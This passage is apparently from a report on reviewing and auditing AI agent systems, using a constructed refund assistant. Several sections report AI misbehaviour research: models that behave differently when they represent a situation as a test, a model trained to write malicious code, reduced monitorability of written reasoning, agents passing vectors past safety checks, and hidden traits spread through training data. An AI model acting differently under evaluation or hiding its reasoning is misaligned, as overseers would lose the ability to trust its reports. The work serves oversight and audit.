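The first row isn't strictly comparable with the next two, because Zhang and colleagues gave the two parts of the benchmark equal weight while Deng and colleagues pooled them, but newer models clearly helped. The best 2025 method for finding the exact step, which shows the model the log one step at a time, was right 22.3% to 27.2% of the time with the 2026 models. Accuracy with binary search, in which the model repeatedly picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, rose from about 14% to between 31.5% and 37.5%. DeFA's method beat the best of seven other methods by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. When Deng and colleagues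 removed the links that showed how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy with one model fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. A graph of dependencies therefore helps a model find faults, but they didn't test whether the same graph would help a person.

These are the designers' own figures, and they are much worse for long runs, where a reviewer most needs help. In Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA identified the right step only 17.2% of the time.

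A reviewer who also reads the steps around the highlighted one may gain little from using DeFA instead of a single prompt. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the right one in 69.0% to 71.7% of runs, compared with 60.9% to 72.8% for a single prompt. Both ranges make the methods look more accurate than they are, because many of these runs have ten steps or fewer, and three steps either way can cover most of the run.

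Naagarajan and Streif compare such scores with rules that ignore the content of the trace. In the τ-bench runs where most failures were the agent giving up, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the convention for labeling these failures is to place the fault at the step where the agent gave up. On the two parts of Who&When, the best such rules score 12% and 16%, or about 15% overall. A single prompt to a 2026 model is therefore hardly better than a rule that ignores the trace's content, while DeFA is clearly better.

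The higher scores on Who&When Pro may not carry over to ordinary failures. Its runs each contain one inserted error and tend to be shorter than real runs, which often contain several errors. Even on Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the right type of error in only 34% to 41% of cases. An interface that used DeFA to label a step "hallucination" would be right about which step failed more often than about the type of error.

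### What a highlighted "root cause" is worth

A root cause highlighted in an interface is a suggestion about where to start reading. According to the Who&When figures, the best current method highlights the wrong step about half the time, and about five times in six in runs of more than 32 steps. A red box labelled "root cause" could make reviewers overconfident, as the green ticks may have done in the third Magentic-UI study. None of these benchmarks includes human reviewers, so they don't show whether a highlight helps or misleads them.

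The labels used to compute the scores are also less certain than a single red box suggests. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one marked error in 81% of 143 TRAIL traces. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several plausible explanations, and that sampling a model repeatedly can find them. If so, an interface should list a few candidates instead of one.

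The view should also show whether a later step corrected the error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing methods often pick out minor slips that later checks can correct, such as formatting errors, and miss the decisive error.

Highlights also depend on someone knowing that the run failed. Who&When and Who&When Pro contain only failed runs, but the refund trace has no error status and ends with a polite reply. Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which compares a model's internal activity with activity from successful runs, can help people decide which runs to read. But if 5% of runs fail and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the successful ones, only about one alert in four is a real failure.

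Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful when many are considered together. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written instructions of agents that edit spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agents were 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate than when the revisions used an existing tool's diagnoses. In one system with four agents, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, despite poor results on single runs. A shop could use such counts to decide which component to examine first, but it shouldn't rely on one highlight to decide who was responsible for a customer's refund.

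For a single case, the highlight would be more useful with a replay result beside it. In the constructed refund trace, the note might read: "Possible cause: policy passage. Refund refused in 9 of 10 replays with the current rule, and in 1 of 10 without it." A reviewer could then see the evidence and ask for the same test on the customer's claim about a manager.

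## What can a diagram not show about a learned component?

A replay shows how the refund assistant's model responds to one edited conversation. A reviewer usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the model will pay the next customer who claims that a manager agreed. No drawing of the system can show that, however detailed. But a reviewer can use a complete and correct drawing to work out how much the shop could lose if the model made the worst possible decision.

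### The €100 limit, enforced or only written down

Claims about reach describe what a component can access or change, whatever it decides, while claims about behaviour describe what it will decide. The constructed refund assistant's €100 limit could mean that the assistant cannot refund more than €100, which is a claim about reach, or that it will not decide to, which is a claim about behaviour.

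In the shop's drawing, connection 6 has the label "refunds up to €100". Suppose the payment tool enforces this by checking every request from the agent:

payment = amount requested, if that amount is €100 or less

payment = 0, if it is more

The tool's code limits every payment to €100, so a reviewer can confirm the limit by reading the code, without knowing anything about the model. The limit would hold even if the vendor replaced the model, a customer tricked it, or it requested random amounts.

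A diagram can show a limit with the same label on the same arrow whether the limit is enforced in code or only stated in the prompt. If it is only stated in the prompt, it depends on the model's decisions, however many tests the model has passed. A drafter could use RAD-AI's non-determinism boundary to show the difference, placing the check on one side of the line or the other, but a reviewer would still have to look at the code to confirm the placement.

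The tool also has to pay larger refunds that the approver has accepted, so it must identify the caller. If the agent and the approver use the same password, the agent can send a €500 order that looks like the approver's. The claim also fails if the drawing leaves out a connection, as the shop's drawing left out the overnight retry job.

Even an enforced limit applies to only one call. In 40 calls a day, the agent could pay out €4,000. It could also split a €300 refund into three calls and bypass the approver. If nothing limits the number of calls, readers can't work out a daily maximum from the diagram. To set one, the shop could have the payment tool add up the agent's refunds for each order and each day, and refuse any call that would take either total over its limit.

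Such maximums are a poor guide to the likely loss. An agent that could pay out €4,000 a day may make €50 of unjustified payments, or none. A refund within the limit can also be wrong, as the €80 kettle refund was. Nor does the diagram show how people will decide. It can show that a €300 refund needs the approver's acceptance, but not whether the approver will reject an unjustified one.

### What a drawing of the layers leaves out

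A neural network diagram shows the inside of the model's box, but a reviewer can't use it to predict the model's decisions. It shows what programmers chose before training. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists these choices, which include the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the connections between units and the learning procedure. The paper contrasts this architecture with the learned structure, which emerges during training and determines how the network turns an input into an output.

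Suppose the shop trains two copies of its intake classifier. One learns from correctly labelled messages, and the other from the same messages with the labels "refund" and "complaint" swapped. The two copies have identical layer diagrams but classify almost every refund request differently. They differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the diagram shows the layer as one block.

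Printing the weights wouldn't help much either. Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 account of opacity Kästner and Crook draw on, distinguished this problem from commercial secrecy and from readers' lack of technical training. In ordinary software, somebody wrote each rule for a reason that a reader can usually work out. Training instead adjusts a huge number of weights together to reduce errors on examples, and nothing in that process makes the result resemble steps a person would recognise. An expert with all the code, data and weights may therefore still be unable to explain why the component labelled one message "refund".

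Testing can fill part of this gap, but some failures are hard to anticipate. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. Researchers found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and lets people predict it for other objects and labels. A tool that only highlighted the paper label as important would not have explained why CLIP relied on it.

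Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires understanding how the trained parts work together, in addition to testing, because nobody can test every input. Research on CLIP shows that such an understanding can be useful. For language models, researchers usually gain only part of it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that influenced one output of a model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in roughly these steps:

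1. They trained a replacement model. Single neurons in a language model tend to do many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate what the neurons do, using only a few features at a time.
2. They ran one prompt through both models and added error nodes for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how incomplete the graph is.
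3. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to later ones, and held them fixed.
4. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
5. They removed the features and links that contributed little, then grouped related features by hand.
6. They tested the graph by suppressing or replacing a group of features in the original model.

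With everything else fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that handles images and text, defines the contribution of a source feature s to a target t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the link on that prompt. Suppose someone made a graph of the refund assistant's model, and a "request payment" feature received 1.0 from "within the return period", 0.6 from "a manager agreed" and 0.4 from error nodes. Half of its input would come from the return period and a fifth from something nobody could identify.

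In Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the Texas step, because the researchers changed the original model and had grouped and labelled the features before measuring the effect.

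Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They used their own judgement to decide what counted as satisfying, and didn't measure how often a reviewer with a graph would correctly predict the model's next decision.

A graph also applies to only one prompt, since the replacement model with its error terms behaves like the original only on the input for which researchers built it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Because the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, a graph of the refund decision could show that the manager's claim contributed, but not why the model attended to it.

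### What newer interpretability work adds

Some researchers are trying to reduce the manual work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. On two graphs about capital cities, the chosen features had an average "replacement" score of 0.53. This score is the share of influence between prompt and output that passes through those features rather than through error nodes, so nearly half of the influence remained unexplained even in this well-studied example. *ADAG* (2026) also groups features automatically and adds plain-language descriptions.

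Other studies have extended the method to new kinds of model, but with the same narrow scope. In the study of image-and-text models, human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) produces graphs for an image generator, each explaining one feature at one layer, position and generation step, not a whole image.

A different technique from 2026 doesn't try to draw the computation at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to write, either now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

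J = average of (change in final state ÷ change in state at this layer)

Multiplying a state by the matrix J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the list showed that the model had recognised them as a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. For a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list contained "secretly" and "trick".

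The lens also gives reviewers a reason to distrust some tests. In certain safety evaluations, the list contained "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. A model can therefore pass a test partly because it internally represents the situation as a test.

If the word "fake" appeared in the lens's list while the refund assistant's model was reading the manager's claim, a reviewer would have a reason to stop the payment and look closer. The word could mean that the model had represented the claim as false, or the whole conversation as a test, and the reviewer couldn't tell which from the list alone. The absence of such a word would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because the basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or piece of a word). Its lists are also mostly uninterpretable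 in about the first third of the model, and it misses most of the model's features.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a UK AI Security Institute report based on interviews with 25 experts. According to the report, methods that examine a model's internals are promising but not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. Simple detectors trained on internal activity are starting to appear in some products.

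### Why the two kinds of diagram don't join up

In C4, a reader can go from a container down to the code of one function, which is the same in every run. An attribution graph cannot serve the same purpose inside the agent's box, because it covers only one output for one prompt.

The model in the refund trace runs three times. If its payment request is 30 tokens long, fully explaining that one request, for one customer's kettle, could take 30 graphs, one for each token and each with different features.

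An arrow in a data flow diagram also means something different from an arrow in an attribution graph. The first means that data can pass between two components, while the second means that one feature influenced another by a certain amount on one prompt. To connect the two, a reviewer would need a finding that holds across prompts, such as "the model never requests a payment unless the return-period feature is active". Kästner and Crook wrote in 2024 that no existing method came close to explaining the functional structure of a whole trained model, and the graphs from 2026 still explain only one output each.

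The shop can't even build these graphs, because it rents the model from a vendor and has no access to the model's internal activity.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A run view can display this text for every step, and a reviewer can read it without special tools. Taylor calls this text the most informative signal currently available for monitoring, but adds that it is under significant pressure.

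A model's written reasoning is partial evidence because the model can take steps that it doesn't write down. The Texas step in the Dallas example never appeared in the output, and the researchers found it only by examining the model's internals. Written reasoning can also be correct but incomplete. In the refund trace, the model might write that the kettle arrived 20 days ago, the limit is 30 days and a refund is therefore due. That argument is sound under the rule the model received, but it doesn't show whether the model would have refused the refund without the manager's claim. Replays with and without the claim would test this directly.

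A written plan to mislead the approver is a strong reason to intervene, but its absence is only mildly reassuring. It may also be becoming less reassuring, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor.

### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

Every arrow between the refund assistant's components represents something a person can read. In some research systems, the arrows between agents instead represent internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

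While a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token at every layer so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "keys and values". *KVMARK* (2026) explains that when agents exchange text, the first agent writes a message, its internal state is discarded, and the second agent processes the message from the beginning. If both agents use the same model architecture, the first can hand over its cache instead, and the second continues from there.

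*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested one such system, LatentMAS. Its agents might be a planner, a critic, a refiner and a final agent, and according to *SkillMem* (2026), only the final agent writes text. The paper compared LatentMAS with single models and with agents that exchange text, on a range of reasoning and generation tasks, and reported that LatentMAS was consistently more accurate, used fewer tokens and produced output faster. These are the designers' own results, but if they hold up, developers will have a commercial reason to remove the messages that reviewers now read. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, already lists 18 main methods for passing internal vectors between agents. Taylor notes that current systems still communicate in text, and the experts disagreed about whether designs that reason without text will take over.

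Logging the cache would preserve it, but a person still couldn't read it. Suppose a model has 32 layers and, for each token, stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values at each layer. One token then takes 65,536 numbers, and a conversation of 500 tokens takes about 33 million.

Suppose the shop splits its agent in two, so that one agent reads the order record and checks whether a refund is due, and the other writes to the customer. The diagram shows the same arrow whether the agents exchange text or a cache, but a filter can search only the text for the customer's home address. *LCGuard* (2026) warns that safety checks usually cover outputs and tool actions, so they don't control what agents pass to each other in a cache. It proposes altering the cache before sending it, so that private details are harder to reconstruct.

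Researchers can test whether a cache matters without being able to read it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes an audit in which the receiving agent gets a cache from a different example. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an agent scores 6 points higher with another example's cache than with none, and 10 points higher with the right one, then 4 points come from information specific to the current example. The test can show that this information crosses the connection, but not what the information is.

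The €100 limit would remain enforced after this change, because the agent would still have to send the payment tool an amount in a form that ordinary code can check. For the same reason, a shop that adopted such a design could require text for every connection that leads to a payment.

### Training data that passes on hidden traits

Diagrams of a deployed system usually leave out the training data. RAD-AI's data-lineage overlay can add the path from the data to the model, but even someone who read every training example could miss some of the data's effects on the model. In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model's output, although nothing in that output mentions the trait.

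Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied this with animal preferences:

1. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They deleted every response that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained the student, which began as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
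4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. After training, the figure was as high as 50.4% when the researchers trained and tested the model with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and 97.9% when they used a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. All 10,000 examples contained only numbers, so a reviewer who inspected them would have found no mention of wolves.

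The trait can be hidden in how often each number occurs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to start with. Students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the trait, depending on the animal and the model. No single list reveals the trait, but special methods sometimes can. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified it from the changes in the student's weights.

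Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found no effect in the Llama 3.1 family. However, the researchers who discovered subliminal learning found it reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" is therefore well supported only for the open models that Nief and colleagues tested.

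The effect also largely depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. When the researchers removed the default prompt for the test, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A reviewer testing without the prompt would have seen little change from the original 8.9%, even though the model would have behaved very differently for users who had the prompt.

These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences and don't show that a willingness to pay refunds can spread in the same way. But they are a good reason to record where a model's training data came from, including whether another model wrote it, and to test the model with the exact prompt the deployed system uses.

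### What to write on the box

A drafter can't draw what the refund assistant's model will decide, but can write down what people have measured and what they haven't. This is a constructed example of such a label, with invented test results:

| Entry | For the agent in the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Vendor's model, version of 20 August 2026; scaffolding 3.2; prompt of 1 September 2026 |
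| Limits enforced outside the model | €100 per call and 40 calls a day, both checked in the payment tool's code |
| Tested range | 1,150 conversations in English, each with up to ten customer messages, with the deployed prompt |
| Unjustified refunds paid | 12 of 400 (3%; 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.2%) |
| Justified refunds refused | 24 of 600 (4%; 2.7% to 5.9%) |
| Instructions hidden in policy passages | Followed in 0 of 150 tests |
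| Not tested | Other languages; longer conversations; text from web searches |
| Not known | Whether another model wrote part of the training data; whether the model behaves differently in tests; why it pays in the 12 wrong cases |

The two error rates need separate rows, as they do in tests of human reviewers. The sixth row shows that the model never followed hidden instructions in the test, but the true rate for similar cases could still be up to about 2%, by the rule of thumb for connections that don't appear in a sample.

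Error rates also apply only to the mix of cases in the test. Customers who want money they aren't owed can reword their claim and try again. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 40 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^40). The shop could lower that chance by limiting the number of attempts per order, and ordinary code can enforce that limit too.

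"Not tested" and "not known" are separate entries because the shop would handle them differently. It can test the agent in French next week, but it would have to ask the vendor about the training data. There may be nobody who can explain the 12 wrong payments. Writing these gaps on the box also avoids the ambiguity of missing labels in the Hamburg diagrams.

The label needs a rule for when its entries expire. If the vendor replaces the model or the shop edits the prompt, the test results no longer describe the deployed agent, and the drafter should mark them out of date until someone repeats the tests. The limits in the payment tool stay valid until someone changes the tool or adds another route to it.

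## What can an outside auditor see when suppliers withhold parts of the system?

Only the vendor can supply some of the facts missing from the refund assistant's label, such as where the model's training data came from. The shop can at least ask because it has a contract with the vendor, which an outside auditor usually lacks. The shop can give the auditor its code, the payment tool's log and the full trace of the kettle refund, but for the language model, the shop has only the text it sent and received.

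### The accountability horizon

A company in an AI supply chain generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see. This point varies by company and by chain.

In the constructed refund assistant, suppose the vendor runs its model on a cloud company's computers and uses another firm's content filter. The shop's contract mentions the cloud company but not the filter, so the shop's horizon lies between the cloud company and the filter's maker. A drafter could mark the horizon on the data flow diagram with a line behind the vendor's model and the note "other suppliers unknown".

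| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The chat and the refund | The classifier, the vendor and the reason for the decision |
| Shop | Its own software, the text exchanged with the vendor, the names of the vendor and the cloud company | The filter's maker, and what happens between prompt and reply |
| Vendor | The prompt, the reply and its own suppliers | Whether the policy passage is current, and whether the payment tool enforces the €100 limit |
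| Auditor hired by the shop | Whatever the shop provides, and the results of the auditor's own tests | Whatever the shop can't see |

The vendor also sees only part of the system. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers often don't know how customers will use a service, while customers don't know how the provider built it. In many cases, nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks. The vendor of the refund assistant's model could not tell from the prompt that the 30-day rule was out of date.

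The chain can also differ from run to run, because the output of one service may trigger a call to another. If the vendor sends only suspicious messages to the outside filter, the filter's maker is involved in only some conversations. An auditor can't look up the supply relationships between organisations either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

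Customers are affected as well. EU data protection law gives people a right to know who received their personal data. But Cobbe and colleagues explain that a company that doesn't know the recipients can name categories of recipient instead. A customer of the shop might learn only that her address went to "providers of AI services".

### What one box can hide

The vendor is within the shop's horizon, but the shop may still be unable to see inside the vendor's service. The box labelled "language model" could contain any of the following.

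| Hidden part | What it could do to a refund request | What an auditor might notice from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Send some requests to a cheaper model, so that two customers with the same claim get different decisions | Differences in speed or style, which don't identify the model |
| Filter | Block or rewrite the reply before it reaches the shop | The same stock refusal to many different prompts |
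| Added instructions | Make the model more lenient towards complaints | Very little, unless the model repeats them |
| Vendor's own tools | Add text from a web search to the prompt | Facts in the reply that the shop never sent |
| Version change | Change the decision although the model's name stays the same | Different results when the auditor repeats a test |

According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt but can see only that prompt, and the companies that deploy a model often don't know what others have added. If the vendor's instructions favoured the customer in disputes, the shop's developers could rewrite their own prompt many times without finding out why the agent was so generous.

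The shop's telemetry records a model name for each response, and that name could reveal some routing. But the vendor normally supplies the name, so the record is only as reliable as the vendor's reporting.

An auditor needs many tests to detect a change that the vendor hasn't announced. Suppose a new version of the agent doubles the share of unjustified refund requests it pays, from the 3% on the shop's label to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 750 unjustified test requests before it and another 750 after it. With the 400 requests on the label, the chance is only about one in two. A dated entry in a change log would show the auditor when to repeat the tests, but not whether the agent had got worse.

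### How much suppliers publish

Two indices measure what AI companies disclose. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 agents, using public sources and corrections from the companies, with a cutoff at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%).

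Agents for business use, which most resemble the refund assistant, had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party tests. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

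These figures measure public documentation, not safety. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they had no information and "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent. The Hamburg diagrams did not make this distinction.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of seven, which included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on models from these three companies, so an auditor will often deal with a supplier from the middle group.

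The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators and added companies for 2025. Part of the decline is real, though, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computation it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

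Several indicators concern the contents of the vendor's box, including the default system prompt, the change log, the rules for naming and retiring versions, and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run). An auditor can't tell from a company's total score which of these it discloses. A company earns the point for the system prompt by disclosing the default prompt for at least one distribution channel, so it could publish the prompt for its consumer chatbot and keep secret whatever it adds to requests from businesses like the shop. None of the 100 indicators is specifically about routing.

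### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system must contain. The European Commission's *Annex 4*, in a copy from May 2026, includes a description of the architecture that explains "how software components build on or feed into each other" and how they fit into the overall processing. A structural diagram could provide much of this, although the annex requires a description rather than a drawing. The documentation must contain the listed items "as applicable to the relevant AI system" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex IV*), so there may be disputes about how much detail a particular system needs. A diagram with the vendor's entire service as one box would show what the service receives and returns, but not which filters or models it contains.

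Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems. To do this, according to *EAM Diagrams* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner), overseers must know what the system can and can't do, and they need a suitable interface. When a supplier withholds information, overseers may lack that knowledge even if the interface is good. An approver who learned the model's weaknesses in June may be wrong about them in July if the vendor has replaced the model without saying so.

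In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues raised a related problem with the draft Act. A company that used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could become responsible for training and testing requirements it couldn't meet, because only the provider controls those steps. An auditor would have to check how far this criticism applies to the final text.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI embedded in products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Commission's copy of the annex predates the amendment, so auditors preparing for 2027 should compare its wording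 with the amended Act.

The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the same agent might if the shop used it to decide which customers may buy on credit.

### A published diagram of a working system

Outsiders can study the diagrams of AI4DRPM, the system for analysing EU law, because its documentation is on the EU institutions' code-sharing site. The diagram of the present system has 17 boxes and 21 connections. Sixteen boxes show parts such as the web interface, the task queue, the databases and the registry of models. The other box, labelled "LLM APIs", stands for every language model the system calls.

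The diagram partly answers two of the reviewer's six questions. For "What parts exist?", it details the system's own software but doesn't identify the language models or their vendors. The accompanying text mentions an "OpenAI-compatible API", but many companies accept requests in that format, so the reviewer can't tell which one receives the legal texts.

For "What can reach what?", the diagram shows two routes to the language models, one through locally run pipelines and one through a service called Haystack Enterprise. It doesn't show who operates that service. It also has no arrow from a model's answer back to the database, probably because the arrows represent requests, not data movement.

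Comparing the diagrams of the current and planned systems raises a question about access to Cellar, the EU's store of legal documents. At present, a one-way arrow leads from the system to Cellar. In the planned version, a two-way arrow connects Cellar to a new database that the AI pipelines can search. The two-way arrow may mean only that requests go one way and documents the other, or it may mean that the system will be able to change what is in Cellar. An auditor could find out which by checking the planned access rights.

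The other four questions need different evidence. No person appears in either diagram, so a reader can't tell who could stop an analysis. The text mentions a log file, but not whether it includes prompts and replies, which an investigator would need to reconstruct a past case. The diagrams look like guides for developers, who may not need them to show this information.

### What to collect

Schnitzer and colleagues propose a description of AI systems made specifically for risk assessment, with three diagrams based partly on C4:

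- The Environment Diagram covers the system's purpose, operating conditions, interfaces, inputs and outputs, and the people who use it, oversee it or feel its effects.
- The Architecture Diagram shows how data passes through the system, with separate symbols for learned components, other components and the data itself.
- The Modeling Diagram covers the training, validation and test data, the choice of model and learning method, and the points at which developers may have gone back a step.

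The Architecture Diagram has rules that a program could check. One rule allows arrows only between data and components, never directly between two components. In the refund assistant, the drafter would have to put a symbol for the prompt between the scaffolding and the vendor's model, which would make it obvious that data leaves the shop. Another rule requires every component to have at least one input. The shop's original drawing breaks this rule because no arrow leads to the policy index. The drafter could fix this by adding the agent's search query as an input, but might instead add the shop's published return rules, which would direct an auditor to the source of the outdated 30-day limit.

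An auditor can't use these rules to detect what a vendor has left out. A diagram with a single box that receives a prompt and returns text is valid, and so is one with a chain of five boxes, a router and two filters. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams may be incomplete if a system uses another company's model, and call this a problem for all AI documentation. They based their requirements on interviews with data scientists. They compared the method with C4 and one other approach themselves, but did not test whether assessors find more risks with it.

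Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, start from the auditor's questions. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering concrete questions about a system. Some evidence is static, such as a record of design decisions, and some is dynamic, such as logs from the running system. An audit has four steps:

1. Set the goal and choose the questions, using a description of the main data flows and algorithms.
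2. Decide which evidence would answer them, and arrange to collect it in a form that combines records from different components.
3. Collect the evidence while the system runs, automatically where possible.
4. Analyse it and report the results.

In one of the two projects behind AuditMAI, a federal agency used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to know how the software's average confidence for each type of information changed over time. The other project was a health data platform, where one question was whether the software had checked patients' consent. Waltersdorfer and colleagues advise against collecting everything, which is seldom feasible and can harm privacy.

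Under this definition, a system can be auditable for one question but not for another. An auditor can check whether the payment tool checked the limit before it sent €80 if the shop kept the right log. The auditor can find out which version of the model requested the payment only if the vendor provides reliable version records. The shop's records can't show whether the vendor's filter changed the reply. An auditor could therefore list the questions before the audit and note who holds the evidence for each.

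AuditMAI helps with selecting and combining evidence, but has no procedure for when a supplier refuses to provide it. Part of the method exists as a prototype, and a full evaluation is left to future work.

### Withholding and confidential access

Suppliers can have good reasons to keep information from the public. Someone who knows a filter's exact rules can reword an attack until it passes. Routing rules and system prompts may have taken months to develop, and competitors could copy them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers commercial confidentiality the most likely reason suppliers don't pass on what they know about risks.

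These reasons are stronger for some information than for others. The date of a version change gives an attacker very little, so security is a poor reason to withhold it. The wording of a filter would be more useful to an attacker, but the vendor could still show it to an auditor who has agreed not to publish it. A small shop may not be able to negotiate such access, because contracts for AI services are typically "take-it-or-leave-it", according to Cobbe and colleagues. A regulator or a very large customer has a better chance.

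| Arrangement | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | What the vendor claims about its service | Whether the service works that way |
| Tests through the shop's account | How often the agent made mistakes in the tested cases on those dates | Which hidden part caused them, and whether the results still hold |
| Advance notice of version changes | Which earlier test results are out of date | Whether the vendor reports every change |
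| Confidential inspection of logs, filters and instructions | Which parts handled a given request, and in which version | Why the trained model responded as it did |
| A certificate from another assessor | That an assessment took place | What it covered and found, if the assessor doesn't say |

HubSpot's Breeze agents, which Staufer and colleagues examined as a case study, illustrate the last row. HubSpot reports that a security firm has tried to break into the product but doesn't publish the methods or results. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the firm tested the attacks that matter most for an agent, such as instructions hidden in a customer's message.

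Confidential inspection gives the auditor much more information, but readers of the audit report can't check the evidence themselves. The auditor can partly make up for this by publishing the questions, the sample size and the limits of the access. For the refund assistant, for example, the auditor might write: "In 40 randomly chosen refund conversations from August, the vendor's logs show the same model version each time. The vendor did not let us read the filter's rules." Readers could then work out that, if the logs are accurate, up to about 7% of August's refund conversations might have involved another version.

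An auditor can check some things without the vendor's cooperation, such as whether the payment tool enforces the €100 limit. A shop whose vendor discloses little therefore has a reason to put its most important limits in software that an auditor can read.

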